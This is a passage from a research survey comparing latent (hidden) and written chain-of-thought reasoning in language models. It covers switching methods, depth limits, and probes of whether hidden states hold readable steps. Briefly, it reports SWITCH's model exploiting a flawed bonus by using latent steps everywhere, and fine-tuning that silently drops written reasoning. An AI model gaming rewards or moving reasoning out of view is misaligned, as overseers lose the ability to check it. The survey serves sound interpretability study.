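| Dualformer | Direct | 80.0 | – |
| Complete traces | Written | 93.3 | 1,538 |
| Dualformer | Written | 97.6 | 854 |
| Dualformer | Model's choice | 96.6 | 617 |

These figures count a maze as solved if any of 64 attempts finds a shortest path, so a single attempt would do worse. But a score that averages over all 64 attempts also rose in direct mode, from 0.50 to 0.91 out of 1. As with CODI's shared weights, training the model to write steps improved its answers when it wrote none. Mixing complete traces with solutions that had no trace worked less well in both modes, whatever the proportions, so the partial traces seem to matter.

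When Dualformer could choose whether to write a trace, a larger share of its successful solutions included one on mazes that were bigger or had more walls. It may have written traces more often on harder mazes, or its attempts without a trace may just have failed more often there. After training on mazes with 30% to 50% walls, the model solved none of the test mazes with 10% or 20% walls, even when it wrote a trace.

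The gains were much smaller for language models. Su and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on detailed solutions to MATH problems, dropping each step with 20% probability. Compared with fine-tuning on the full solutions, this raised accuracy from 19.7% to 20.5% with written steps and from 13.1% to 13.8% without them.

### Thinking switches in current models

In current hybrid models, the user or the surrounding software makes this choice. Wang and colleagues measured how much reasoning leaks into replies with thinking off, and identified four training changes that separate the modes better. Developers can use more data overall, include moderately more non-thinking examples, draw the thinking and non-thinking examples from different questions, and teach the model to reason before introducing the switch. Together, these changes cut the average non-thinking reply on MATH-500 from 1,085 tokens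 to 585 while maintaining accuracy in both modes. The word "wait" and similar signs of reasoning became much rarer, though a 585-token reply still has plenty of room for written steps.

### Learning when to think

In *Switch-Reasoner*, Fang, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained vision-language models, which take images as well as text, to choose between answering straight away and calling an imaginary tool for thinking. If a model calls the tool, it gets a follow-up message with an instruction to reason before answering. Only text carries over from the choice to the reasoning.

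Reinforcement learning can easily push such a model into always thinking or never thinking, because the model uses a mode more if it earns more reward early. The training therefore compares the accuracy of the two modes after each batch. If direct answers are more accurate but rare, attempts with thinking earn less reward in the next batch, and the same applies in reverse. A further safeguard applies when one mode has almost disappeared.

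Fang and colleagues also have the model try each training question several times in both modes. The model gets a bonus for choosing to think where thinking clearly helped, and for answering directly where direct answers were reliable and did better. Neither choice gets a bonus where the comparison is unclear.

They tested two sizes of Qwen3-VL on 11 tasks, with these results:

| Model | Training | Mathematics | General questions | Overall score | Replies with thinking (%) |
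|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | Always thinks | 71.9 | 64.8 | 70.7 | 100 |
| 4B | Never thinks | 43.4 | 64.1 | 65.0 | 0 |
| 4B | Switches | 67.2 | 68.3 | 71.6 | 52 |
| 8B | Always thinks | 73.6 | 66.2 | 71.9 | 100 |
| 8B | Never thinks | 48.2 | 64.0 | 65.8 | 0 |
| 8B | Switches | 68.8 | 68.8 | 72.2 | 38 |

With switching, the models thought on about half of the questions or fewer, and their overall scores stayed level or rose. The 8B model's gain of 0.4 points is about the size of the reported variation. Both models lost nearly 5 points in mathematics, probably because they sometimes answered immediately when they needed to think. The gains came from general questions, where thinking every time had helped little.

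If the models mostly skipped thinking on questions that would have needed only a short chain of thought, they saved fewer tokens than the share of replies with thinking suggests.

### Blending tokens when the model is unsure

*The Latent Space* (2026), a survey of hidden computation in language models, describes a growing group of methods that alternate between hidden search and writing. SwiReasoning, from Shi, Asi and colleagues (2025), in *SwiReasoning*, is one that needs no training. In its hidden mode, the model doesn't pick a token. Its next input is an average of all the token vectors, weighted by their probabilities:

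$$\tilde e_t = \sum_v p_t(v)\,e(v).$$

If the model gives 36 a probability of 0.7 and 28 a probability of 0.3, the next input is 0.7 times the vector for 36 plus 0.3 times the vector for 28. This blends token vectors instead of reusing a hidden state, so it isn't strictly a latent step, but it does avoid committing to one token.

The switch depends on the entropy of the next-token probabilities, which is high when the model is unsure. Suppose the entropy is 1.2 when a stretch of blending begins. As soon as it falls below that, say to 0.9, the model goes back to writing, and 0.9 becomes the new reference. The model can return to blending when the entropy rises above 0.9, but only after a minimum number of written steps (512 in the best setting). Without this delay, brief moments of uncertainty would keep interrupting the written reasoning. The blended inputs stay in the context, so the written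 steps can use them.

The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over GSM8K, MATH-500, GPQA-Diamond and the 2024 and 2025 AIME, with no tight limit on tokens.

| Model | Written chain | Blending throughout | Switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 60.2 | 58.1 | 62.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 78.9 | 77.5 | 80.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 82.4 | 80.2 | 84.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 59.5 | 51.5 | 61.3 |

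Blending throughout did worse than writing on every model, and switching did better than either. Some of the gain probably comes from tuning. With other delays between 64 and 1,024 steps, Qwen3-1.7B averaged 61.0% to 61.7% on the same five benchmarks, 0.8 to 1.5 points above the written chain, compared with 2.7 points above it at the chosen delay. The method also mixes in the vector for the end-of-thinking marker when the model returns to writing, and mixing in too much of that vector lowered the average to 39%.

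Shi and colleagues report that SwiReasoning improves token efficiency by 57% to 79%. They define efficiency as accuracy divided by tokens, relative to a full written chain, so these figures are not the percentage of tokens saved. For example, a run with half the tokens and 80% of the accuracy would count as 60% more efficient. They shorten runs by limiting the number of switches and making the model answer once it exceeds the limit.

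Accuracy depends a good deal on the details of the rule. In *TARPO*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tried a simpler version that blends whenever entropy exceeds 0.5, with no delay. On Qwen2.5-7B it averaged 52.8% on five mathematics benchmarks, below the written chain's 56.1%.

TARPO replaces the rule with a small component that uses the hidden state to choose between writing and blending at every token. Reinforcement learning trains this component together with the rest of the model. The trained model averaged 62.9%, compared with 62.5% for ordinary reinforcement learning on written chains. On science and programming tests, a 3-billion-parameter version used 18% fewer tokens and scored 55.4% instead of 53.9%. Most of TARPO's improvement over the original model therefore comes from reinforcement learning, and switching adds a little.

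### Latent steps first, then a written check

LaTER switches only once. The model begins with latent steps and then writes out a chain of thought and an answer. In the version without training, a fixed matrix built from the model's own input and output layers turns each hidden state into the next input:

$$e_{s+1} = W_a h_s.$$

The latent phase ends when entropy rises above 7 or when the hidden state would decode to a marker that ends the thinking or the reply. The model keeps the computation from its latent steps, so the written chain can build on it.

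SwiReasoning switches from hidden to written steps when entropy falls, while LaTER switches when it rises. Both papers describe their rule as a way to stop exploring at the right time. The rules may conflict because the methods' hidden inputs differ, but entropy evidently isn't a general signal that a model is ready to write.

Li and colleagues also trained a version on about 70,000 problems. For each problem, a stronger model wrote a short plan and then a shortened chain. Training used about one latent step for every two tokens in the plan, or 41 steps on average. The model learned to use the latent steps from the loss on the written chain and answer, and learned when to end them from a separate loss term.

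The table shows accuracy in percent for Qwen3-14B, with the average number of tokens in parentheses. The counts include latent steps.

| Version | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written chain | 70.0 (15,730) | 93.4 (3,472) | 62.6 (6,301) |
| Written chain, trained on the same data | 73.3 (12,687) | 94.0 (3,014) | 61.1 (5,885) |
| LaTER, no training | 73.3 (10,661) | 97.2 (2,887) | 60.6 (4,445) |
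| LaTER, trained | 80.0 (10,575) | 96.4 (2,541) | 63.1 (3,885) |

On the AIME, the untrained version of LaTER solved only one more problem than the original model. The trained version solved two more than a model trained on the same data without latent steps. The token savings are more convincing, since on all seven benchmarks in the study, trained LaTER used fewer tokens than the model trained without latent steps.

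The untrained version was less reliable on other models. MATH-500 accuracy fell from 97.6% to 93.6% on OLMo3-32B-Think and from 82.6% to 79.8% on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. On Qwen3-14B, taking a fixed number of latent steps instead of using the entropy rule reached at most 63.3% accuracy on the AIME, well below that of the written chain.

Even the trained version of LaTER probably does nearly all of its reasoning in writing, since it takes only a few dozen latent steps and then writes thousands of tokens. The latent steps may help the model settle on an approach sooner.

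### A learned token for entering latent steps

In June 2026, Yang and colleagues released SWITCH, a method that lets the model decide where to take latent steps. They add one token that starts a latent stretch and another that ends it. Training begins with written solutions in which these tokens surround the passages where the original model was unsure. The next stage gradually replaces the text between the tokens with latent steps, as in Coconut. Converting all the passages in a solution together worked better than converting them one at a time.

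Reinforcement learning comes last, and here latent steps cause a technical problem. The usual method compares how likely the current model is to produce each sampled token with how likely it was when it made the attempt:

$$\rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(x_t \mid \text{earlier inputs})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(x_t \mid \text{earlier inputs})}.$$

A latent step has no sampled token, so it has no such ratio. SWITCH computes the ratio only for written tokens, including the two that start and end each latent stretch, and replays the original latent vectors between them. The reward therefore trains when the model switches and what it writes, but it doesn't directly train the latent steps, which get their content mainly from the earlier stage.

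On MATH-500, SWITCH scored 79.3% with 1,721 written tokens, compared with 80.6% and 2,079 tokens for fine-tuning on written chains. On GSM8K, it scored 89.2% with 1,608 tokens, compared with 88.6% and 1,819. SWITCH therefore wrote 17% fewer tokens on MATH-500 and 12% fewer on GSM8K at about the same accuracy, but these counts exclude its latent steps. It scored far higher than Coconut and CODI, which wrote only about 10 tokens per problem, so much of its lead probably comes from writing.

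It is less clear how much reinforcement learning improved the latent reasoning. The main text reports that accuracy on problems where the model used latent steps rose from 66.7% to 79.3%. An appendix gives 67.8% instead of 79.3% for what appears to be the same checkpoint, which would make the gain only about one point. Without the latent steps, the model still solved 70% of MATH-500 problems, close to the 72.6% reported for that training run.

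The reward was also flawed because it included a bonus for correct answers that used latent steps. Late in training, the model began to use these steps on every problem, about 13 times each, while its average reward gradually fell. Yang and colleagues used a checkpoint from before this happened.

HybridAgents (Zou et al., October 2026) applies a similar design to models that use tools over several turns. A small added network turns each hidden state into an input vector, and training pushes that vector towards the one for the written token it replaces. The model returns to text when the token nearest to the vector is the one that ends the hidden steps. Ordinary agents can reread a transcript at each turn, but a transcript would omit the hidden steps, so HybridAgents keeps the stored computation from all earlier turns.

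Zou and colleagues tested HybridAgents on versions of Qwen3 with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, using 11 benchmarks. They report an average improvement of 10.4%, with 35.5% to 54.7% fewer tokens. Those averages compare HybridAgents with a mixture of written and latent methods, so they don't show how much it improves on written reasoning alone.

### How fine-tuning can remove the written mode

A model that reasons well in writing can stop doing so after further training. In *Reasoning-Trace Collapse*, Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026) fine-tuned four reasoning models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on chemistry questions whose answers included explanations but no separate chain of thought. They then counted how often each model still wrote a complete chain of thought before its answer.

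For Qwen3-8B and Nemotron-7B, that share fell to 0% on chemistry questions, while accuracy rose to between 50% and 57%. The models had learned to put explanations in their answers, so this isn't evidence that the reasoning moved into hidden states. But anyone who checked only accuracy would have missed the change.

The loss also appeared in school mathematics, which wasn't part of the fine-tuning. Qwen3-8B wrote a complete chain for only 60% of GSM8K problems. It got 80% of all the problems right, and 98% of those where it wrote a complete chain. The model could apparently still reason in writing but did so less often, although the problems where it wrote a complete chain may also have been easier.

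The format of the training examples had a large effect. Llama-R1-8B stopped writing chains on chemistry questions when the examples had no thinking block, but kept 71% of them when the examples had an empty block. Qwen3-8B did better on GSM8K when the examples had no block, which isn't its default format.

Training on examples with an empty thinking block can teach a model to skip written reasoning. The simplest remedy is to keep the block but exclude it from the loss, so that the model learns only from the answer. This preserved most of the written reasoning on GSM8K and programming problems for Qwen3-8B and Nemotron-7B, and much more of it on chemistry than standard fine-tuning did.

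Another remedy is to have a stronger model write the missing chains. When Twist and colleagues used GPT-5-mini for this, Llama-R1-8B still wrote complete chains nearly 100% of the time, but Olmo-3-7B did so on only 22% of GSM8K problems, compared with 69% when the empty block was excluded from the loss. In most of its failures, Olmo began a chain but didn't finish it.

### Pretraining for both modes

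Dualformer comes closest to a model that is trained from the start to work in two modes and tested in both. But its direct mode takes no hidden steps, and the version trained from scratch solves only mazes and box-pushing puzzles. Ouro was tested with and without written steps, but its loops run in both cases. SwiReasoning, LaTER, SWITCH and HybridAgents all start from ordinary pretrained models.

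No developer seems to have published a general-purpose language model that it pretrained to use both written and hidden steps and then tested with each separately, though a little-known one may exist.

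## Whether the gap shrinks with larger models and harder problems

If accuracy falls because a single pass is too shallow, every model fails without a chain of thought once a problem needs more than some number of dependent steps, and only more layers or more passes can raise that limit. If the cause is training instead, better training should improve a model's answers without written steps, even if its layers stay the same.

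Better results from larger models are consistent with either view, because larger models usually have more layers as well as more parameters. The size of the gap can also be misleading. Once a model gets more than 90% of a benchmark right with written steps, it has little room to improve that score. Any improvement without written steps then narrows the gap on that benchmark, even if a new gap opens on harder problems.

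### Larger models on the same problems

On GSM8K, Qwen-2.5-7B got 23.1% of problems right without written steps and Qwen-2.5-32B got 39.9%, according to *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026). Writing the steps added 68 points for the smaller model and 54 for the larger one. The gap narrowed by 14 points because accuracy without written steps rose by about 17 points, while accuracy with them rose by only about 3.

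On GSM-Symbolic, which changes the names and numbers in GSM8K problems, the chain added 65 points for the smaller model and 60 for the larger, so the gap narrowed by less than 6 points. The larger model may have remembered some of the original answers, though with 800 problems per test, sampling error could explain part of the difference. The paper reasonably rejects memorisation as an explanation for the gap, because the gap remained after the names and numbers changed, but this doesn't rule out memorisation as a reason for the narrowing.

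*Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (2026) reports a sharper limit on a task where the model must follow a series of swaps. Without written steps, accuracy on two swaps rose with model size in the Qwen3 family, from 9% to 58%. On four or more swaps, still without written steps, 12 models from three families averaged 4.1%, about the same as the 4.2% expected from guessing. None of these models had more than 14 billion parameters. With written steps, Qwen3-14B made no mistakes even at 24 swaps.

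Lack of practice is a more likely cause of this limit than lack of depth, although the limit's staying the same across model sizes seems to support the depth view. The four-layer transformers described earlier could multiply about 30 permutations in one pass after training on that task. A 14-billion-parameter model has far more layers, so it should be able to handle four swaps even though it must use some of those layers to read the question.

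### How long a problem a model can solve at once

In *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)* (2025), Greenblatt compared generations of models by how long the problems they could solve would take a person, instead of by benchmark score. The test set was the 907 obscure competition problems from the filler experiments, about two thirds of them from an American middle-school contest. Claude Opus 4.5, with thinking on, estimated how many minutes the median AIME participant would need for each problem. The models had to answer without written steps.

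Greenblatt fitted a curve to each model's results, using a method that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had introduced for longer tasks. In its usual form, the curve is

$$P(\text{correct}) = \sigma\big(\beta\,(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)\big).$$

Here $t$ is the estimated human time, $\beta$ sets how quickly accuracy falls as problems get longer, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The *time horizon* $h$ is the length at which the model gets half the problems right. Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 3.5 minutes, and the horizon had doubled every nine months across model generations. If that rate has held, a model released a year after Opus 4.5 would have a horizon of about 9 minutes.

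The main caveat is that the human times are estimates by Opus 4.5. Greenblatt found them roughly reasonable but would have preferred times from real people. If Opus 4.5 overestimates every time by the same factor, the 3.5-minute figure is wrong but the doubling time is right, while an error that grows with difficulty would make both wrong. Opus 4.5 was also one of the models tested, and it may give shorter times to problems it solves easily, which would make its own curve look tidier than it should.

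The time a person needs for a problem doesn't measure its depth, either, because the person may spend much of that time reading or doing sums that a model can do in parallel. In the filler experiments, repeating the problem statement lengthened the horizons of capable models by a factor of about 1.3, roughly as much as three or four months of progress did. Repetition adds no layers to a model, so at least that part of the shortfall didn't come from having too few layers.

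The trend is evidence against a gap that stays fixed whatever developers do, and mild evidence for the training views. The support is only mild because Anthropic doesn't publish the number of layers in its models, and newer ones may simply be deeper. The trend also doesn't show whether the gap is closing. Measuring that would require a horizon for the same models with written steps, and these problems are too easy to provide one, since Opus 4.5 solved 98% of the easier ones when it could reason in writing.

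### Training on chains of 25 tokens and of 350

The best results for latent steps come from short arithmetic chains. *Training Continuous Chain of Thought Models* (Yerram, He and Choi, 2026) tests whether these results extend to longer chains. It compares existing methods with C-MTP, a new method that learns a continuous chain of thought through multi-token prediction.

C-MTP cuts a written chain into spans of $s$ tokens and replaces each span with the average of its token vectors:

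$$z_i = \frac{1}{s}\sum_{j=1}^{s} e\big(c_{(i-1)s+j}\big),$$

where $c_1, c_2, \dots$ are the tokens of the chain and $e$ gives a token's input vector. From the question and the earlier averages, the model learns to predict every token in the next span at once:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{multi}} = -\sum_i \sum_{t \in C_i} \log P_\theta\big(t \mid Q, z_1, \dots, z_{i-1}\big).$$

$C_i$ is the $i$-th span and $Q$ is the question. A second term trains the model to give the answer after the last average. In the pen problem with $s=2$, the model might read the average of "3" and "×" and have to predict "12" and "=" together. At test time, the model samples both tokens, averages their vectors and uses the result as its next input. As in SwiReasoning, these blended inputs aren't latent steps in the strict sense.

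The averages are computed directly from the written chain, so the model can train on all of them in parallel. CODI must generate its latents one after another. In one timing test with the same 1-billion-parameter Llama, its training step took 2.4 times as long. CoLaR, an earlier method, also compresses spans of tokens, but it predicts a probability distribution over the compressed vector. It needed about 50 passes through the data, while C-MTP needed about 5.

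The table gives accuracy in percent for that Llama model after training on chains of equations. Yerram and colleagues took the Coconut figures from the CODI paper and ran the other methods themselves.

| Method | GSM8K | GSM-Hard | Average steps on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written chain | 61.9 | 14.2 | 27 |
| Coconut | 45.3 | 9.9 | 6 |
| CODI | 53.0 | 12.4 | 6 |
| SIM-CoT | 54.0 | 12.5 | 6 |
| CoLaR, 2 tokens per step | 41.2 | 8.9 | 13 |
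| C-MTP, 2 tokens per step | 53.3 | 12.6 | 12 |
| C-MTP, 3 tokens per step | 46.5 | 10.6 | 8 |
| C-MTP, 4 tokens per step | 40.7 | 9.3 | 6 |

The best of these methods reach about 86% of the accuracy of a written chain of thought on GSM8K. SIM-CoT beats CODI by only about one point, which adds to the earlier doubts about how much its decoder helps.

The training set may inflate the accuracy of all these methods, because more than half of its 385,000 problems reduce to just 100 structures, such as multiplying two numbers and then multiplying the result by a third. When Yerram and colleagues trained on half of the three-step structures and tested on the other half, CODI's accuracy fell from 42% on familiar structures to 27% on new ones, and C-MTP's fell from 56% to 43%. LOTUS came within a percentage point of written chains at 3 billion parameters, but it was trained on the same kind of data,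 so that result may not hold for new structures.

The researchers then moved to longer chains, starting with a set that explained the same arithmetic in full sentences. For the longest chains, they had each model write its own solutions to problems from MATH and trained on the correct ones. CODI used six latents on the arithmetic. For MATH, the table gives its best result among runs with 6, 10 and 20 latents. C-MTP used two tokens per step throughout.

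| Problems and model | Written chain length (tokens) | Written chain | CODI | C-MTP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, equations, Llama 1B | 27 | 61.9 | 53.0 | 53.3 |
| GSM8K, sentences, Llama 1B | 70 | 53.7 | 47.8 | 43.5 |
| MATH, own solutions, Llama 1B | 350 | 23.8 | 9.9 | 7.4 |
| MATH, own solutions, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 547 | 52.8 | 14.5 | 14.2 |

On the realistic chains, both methods' accuracy fell to roughly 35% of the written chain's with Llama, and to 24% to 28% with Qwen, the stronger model. Yerram and colleagues conclude that the usual arithmetic tests make such methods look more useful than they are.

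The results don't fit a simple lack of sequential steps, because extra steps didn't improve accuracy. On MATH, C-MTP took an average of 164 steps with Llama and 272 with Qwen, about half as many as the written chains, yet it did no better than CODI with ten. CODI did worse with 20 latents than with ten on both models.

C-MTP's mistakes suggest a different cause. In one problem, Janet has 16 eggs, uses 3 for breakfast and 4 for muffins, and sells the rest for 2 dollars each. The correct answer is 18 dollars. The model correctly computed 16 minus 3 as 13, but then multiplied 13 by 4 to get 52, subtracted 16 and doubled the result to reach 72. During training, the model predicted each step from a correct chain, but at test time it predicted from its own output, so one wrong token could cause errors in everything after it. Predicting two tokens at once also produced errors such as "3*2=6.67",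 where the second token of the span added ".67" to a correct 6.

Latent reasoning can beat written reasoning even when the written chains are long. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, CODI scored 77.1% with six latents, compared with 74.4% for written chains of about 79 tokens. These questions probably need few dependent steps, and a small slip in wording matters less than a wrong digit.

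Besides chain length, harder problems or far less training data could explain the drop on MATH. MATH has only 7,500 training problems, and the models got many of those wrong, so probably no more than a few thousand solutions remained. CODI does much worse with less data, scoring just 21% on GSM8K when trained on 50,000 of the arithmetic problems instead of the full set. The small dataset did not put written reasoning at the same disadvantage, because Llama already scored 24.0% on MATH before any fine-tuning. Yerram and colleagues report no MATH score for a model trained on answers alone, so it is unclear whether the latents contributed anything.

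Current conversion methods have not narrowed the gap on harder problems, but the evidence points to a failure of training more than to a limit set by the number of layers.

### Decisions made in one pass

Jev, a commercial model from TypeSafe AI, never writes steps. Given some text, a question and a list of options, it returns a probability for each option after a single forward pass, in about 0.2 seconds. *What Can't Jev Decide?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures how Jev's accuracy depends on the amount of reasoning a question needs.

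The team measured each question's difficulty by having Qwen3.8-27B answer it ten times with thinking on, then taking the median number of thinking tokens in its correct attempts. They dropped a set of helpfulness ratings on which no model clearly beat always giving the most common rating, and 93 questions that the thinking model got wrong at least half the time. That left 738 questions on subjects such as medical research, bank customers' requests and how company policies apply.

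Jev correctly answered 99% of the questions that needed fewer than 250 thinking tokens, but only 50% of those that needed more than 4,000. Qwen3.8-27B with thinking stayed above 94% throughout, partly because of how the questions were selected. Jev correctly answered 97.5% of the questions that Qwen could answer in one pass and 74% of the other questions. That second group had only 92 questions, and most of Jev's disadvantage came from a single benchmark of policies, dates and multi-step rules.

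The same team also tested whether training a model to reason in writing helps it answer in one pass. They trained Kev, an open imitation of Jev, from both the base Qwen3.5 model and a version that had already learned to think before answering. Each result below is a percentage averaged over three runs.

| Starting model | All questions | Questions that need reasoning | Tracking two or more updates |
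|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, base | 87.2 | 54 | 70 |
| 4B, trained to reason | 87.4 | 58 | 50 |
| 9B, base | 90.1 | 60 | 76 |
| 9B, trained to reason | 90.1 | 59 | 71 |

Reasoning training brought no clear gain on the real questions and hurt performance on the tracking task. This counts against the idea that better written reasoning will by itself improve single-pass answers, but not against methods that train for the transfer directly. In CODI, training on written reasoning also did little to improve latent answers until a matching loss linked the two.

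Such failures don't always come from a lack of depth, as the tracking task shows. Each log records a user joining and leaving projects, mixed with entries about other users, and the model must say which projects the user belongs to at the end. With 16 updates, Jev got 61% right. It got 100% when Yang and colleagues removed the other users' entries, so it could combine all 16 updates in one pass. It also got 99% when they moved the user's entries to the end and replaced everyone else's with essay text of the same length. Most of the errors therefore came from the similarity of the other users' entries, rather than from a lack of depth or the length of the text.

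The task isn't truly serial, because membership of each project depends only on the last entry that mentions it, and a model can check all the projects at the same time. Unlike the larger model, Kev-4B got only 67% right with 16 updates even after the other users' entries were removed, so it also had trouble combining the updates.

### An experiment that would separate the views

A useful test has to distinguish between finding a method and carrying it out. Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026), in *The Depth Ceiling*, came close to doing this with a path-finding task. Several branches of equal length lead from a central point, and the model must name the first point on the branch that ends at a given target. If the branches are A–B–C and D–E–F and the target is F, the model can work back from F to E to D. Longer branches require more steps, and training gives credit only for the final answer.

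A small transformer trained from scratch learned to handle three steps but not four, and adding layers didn't help. GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B reached five after fine-tuning. GPT-5.4, which the researchers could test only with examples in the prompt, reached seven. The standard was generous, since a model passed if it did detectably better than guessing for at least one of the branch counts tested.

Models trained directly on problems with six, seven or eight steps did no better than guessing, yet models trained on five-step problems could solve problems with up to eight. The models that failed evidently had enough layers for eight steps but couldn't discover the method from problems that long. Xu and colleagues also cite earlier work in which small transformers trained on a mixture of short and long problems solved at least 15 steps almost perfectly. When the researchers let models write the steps,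 20 training updates were enough for 20-step problems.

This favours the training views for problems of this length. It doesn't show where the limit lies after the best possible training, which is what the depth view is about. To find out, researchers could take pretrained models with different numbers of layers but similar parameter counts and training data. They would train each model to answer in one pass, starting with short problems and supplying the intermediate results, and record the longest problem it still solves reliably. They would need two tasks with the same wording, one serial, such as products in $A_5$, and one that a shallow circuit can do, such as addition modulo 60.

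If depth is the bottleneck, more training should eventually stop helping on the serial task, and only added layers or loops should then raise the limit, while performance on addition should keep improving. If today's models fall far short for lack of training, the limits on both tasks should rise a long way before the number of layers matters. The small transformers that He and colleagues trained fit part of the first prediction, because their limit rose with depth even when training supplied every running product. Nobody seems to have run the whole comparison on large pretrained models.

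A smaller experiment would narrow down why accuracy fell on MATH. Yerram and colleagues' models can also write long, realistic solutions to grade-school problems. Training CODI and C-MTP on those solutions, with the same problems and number of examples as before, would change only the chains. If the two methods still lost most of their accuracy, the cause would be the length or style of the chains. If they didn't, the cause would be the harder problems or the shortage of examples, and a larger set of solved MATH problems could distinguish between those two.

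## Whether hidden states contain real steps that people can read

A model that answers the pen problem with only "7" may have computed 36 and 28 first, or it may have taken a shortcut. Researchers can't tell which from accuracy alone, so they have to examine the model's internal states, or alter them and see what happens to the answer.

### Tests for hidden steps

A *probe* is a small classifier trained to predict an intermediate value, such as 36, from a hidden state. The *logit lens* needs no training. It applies the model's own output layer to a hidden state partway through the computation and shows which tokens score highest. Both methods can show that a value is present in the hidden state, but not that the model uses it.

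*Activation patching* tests whether the model uses the information in a hidden state. Researchers run the model on the original problem, whose answer is 7, and on an altered one with five boxes of pens instead of three, whose answer is 13. They then copy one hidden state from the original run into the altered run. If the answer changes back to 7, that hidden state carried information the answer depends on.

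Researchers can also run cruder tests on latent steps by deleting them, adding noise to them, or swapping in latent steps from another question. If the answers stay the same, the latent steps had little effect on them. Another test is to plant a misleading pattern in the training data and check whether the model learned the pattern instead of the task.

### CODI on chains of multiplications

In *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, Liang and Pan (2026) used probes, the logit lens and patching to study a three-layer model trained with CODI, which trains a model on written chains and latent steps together. At each step of the task, the model must multiply a running value by the next number, add 1, and keep the remainder after division by 50. With the inputs 6, 9 and 4, the first step gives 6 × 9 + 1 = 55, which leaves 5, and the second gives 5 × 4 + 1 = 21.

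On these two-step problems, the model computed the intermediate value. It was readable with the logit lens at all six latent steps, with an average probability between 36% and 71%. When the second input was altered, patching in the original hidden state just before the first latent step restored every answer. Patching the first latent restored about 80%, and patching the second in the earlier layers restored about 70%. Patching any of the later latents restored none, so the answer depended on the early latents, even though the value was still readable in the later ones.

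The model handled the last input differently, copying it straight to the answer position and combining it there with the intermediate value. Patching the latents did nothing to undo the effect of changing this input.

Both intermediate values appeared in the latents on three-step problems, but only the last one or two appeared on problems with four or more steps. Allowing up to 20 latents on 31-step problems didn't make the earlier values appear, though a probe can miss a value that the model stores in an unexpected form.

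Liang and Pan attribute this to the task, which often discards information. When the divisor is 50, for example, multiplying either 3 or 8 by 10 leaves a remainder of 30, so the model no longer needs to distinguish between 3 and 8. About 59% of the possible multipliers lose information this way, and a model can often do well by following only the last few steps. When the divisor is a prime such as 47, no step loses information. In that setting, accuracy dropped sharply and even the last intermediate value disappeared from the latents.

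A second task, built from arbitrary functions instead of arithmetic, showed the same pattern. This counts against latent steps on the serial tasks where they are most needed, because products in $A_5$ also never lose information. But the evidence comes from very small models and one training method.

### Whether Coconut explores several paths at once

Hao and colleagues claim that Coconut's latents carry out something like a *breadth-first search*, which follows every branch one level at a time instead of committing to a single branch. Their evidence comes from ProsQA, the puzzles about invented categories. In one puzzle, Alex belongs to four categories, and the model must find which one leads to the target.

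When forced to write the next category after one latent, the model gave "lempus" the highest probability, 33%. After two latents, it gave 87% to "rorpus", which can be reached through "grimpus" but not "lempus", so the model had not committed to "lempus" after the first latent. Across the test set, the probabilities were spread over several categories after the first latent and more concentrated after the second.

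*Emergence of Superposition* (2025) also gives some theoretical support for the claim. It argues that training with latents limits how strongly a model can favour any one local match, so several plausible branches keep comparable weights.

But Coconut's accuracy on this task barely depends on its latents. *The Illusion of Superposition?* (Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach, 2026) compares the accuracy, in percent, of trained models with and without their latents. The models trained from scratch used a simplified version of the puzzles.

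| Model | With latents | Without latents |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, fine-tuned | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| SmolLM2-135M, fine-tuned | 93.3 | 92.3 |
| SmolLM2-360M, fine-tuned | 98.7 | 98.0 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B, fine-tuned | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| 2 layers, trained from scratch | 94.5 | 13.8 |
| 4 layers, trained from scratch | 96.2 | 16.0 |
| 8 layers, trained from scratch | 95.2 | 53.0 |
| 12 layers, trained from scratch | 91.2 | 34.1 |

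In the fine-tuned GPT-2, the logit lens showed the final answer as the top prediction from the first position. In a model that wrote a chain of thought, the next category appeared first and the answer appeared only at the end. The fine-tuned model apparently solved the puzzle in one pass and then carried the answer through its latents.

This also suggests another explanation for Hao and colleagues' finding that accuracy rose with more latents. In those tests, the model wrote out the rest of the path and often made mistakes while writing. With more latents, it wrote less, so accuracy could have risen without any search in the latents.

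The models trained from scratch are better evidence for parallel search. Their latents spread probability over the correct next step and other possible ones. Accuracy collapsed when the latents were removed, although some of that drop may come from an input format the models had never seen. Wider hidden states helped these models much more than extra layers did. So a network can learn to hold several paths at once, but fine-tuning a pretrained model, as Coconut usually does, doesn't seem to teach it to do this.

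The evidence that blended tokens, as in SwiReasoning, contain real steps is no stronger. When Rizvi-Martel and colleagues replaced individual blends in QwQ-32B with the single most likely token, the hidden states were almost identical, with an average cosine similarity of 0.996. Most blends were already close to a single token.

### How far the latents affect the answer

Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, swapped reasoning between MMLU questions. Swapping written chains lowered the accuracy of four models by 19 to 50 points, while swapping Coconut's latents changed it by at most 3.4 points and slightly improved two of the models. I wouldn't put much weight on this, since the models had learned to use latents on a different, synthetic task, and many MMLU questions depend more on recall than on step-by-step reasoning.

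The same team planted shortcuts in Coconut's training data. In one experiment, about 75% of the correct answers were option C. On a balanced test, the model then chose C in about 70% of its mistakes, compared with roughly 30% after normal training. In a second experiment, each training question came with a passage full of material related to the right answer. Accuracy was close to 100% when test questions had such a passage, 13% when they didn't, and nearly zero when the passage pointed to a wrong answer.

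That is a severe failure, but the experiments don't include a model trained for just as long on written chains with the same planted patterns. Such a model might have learned the shortcuts too.

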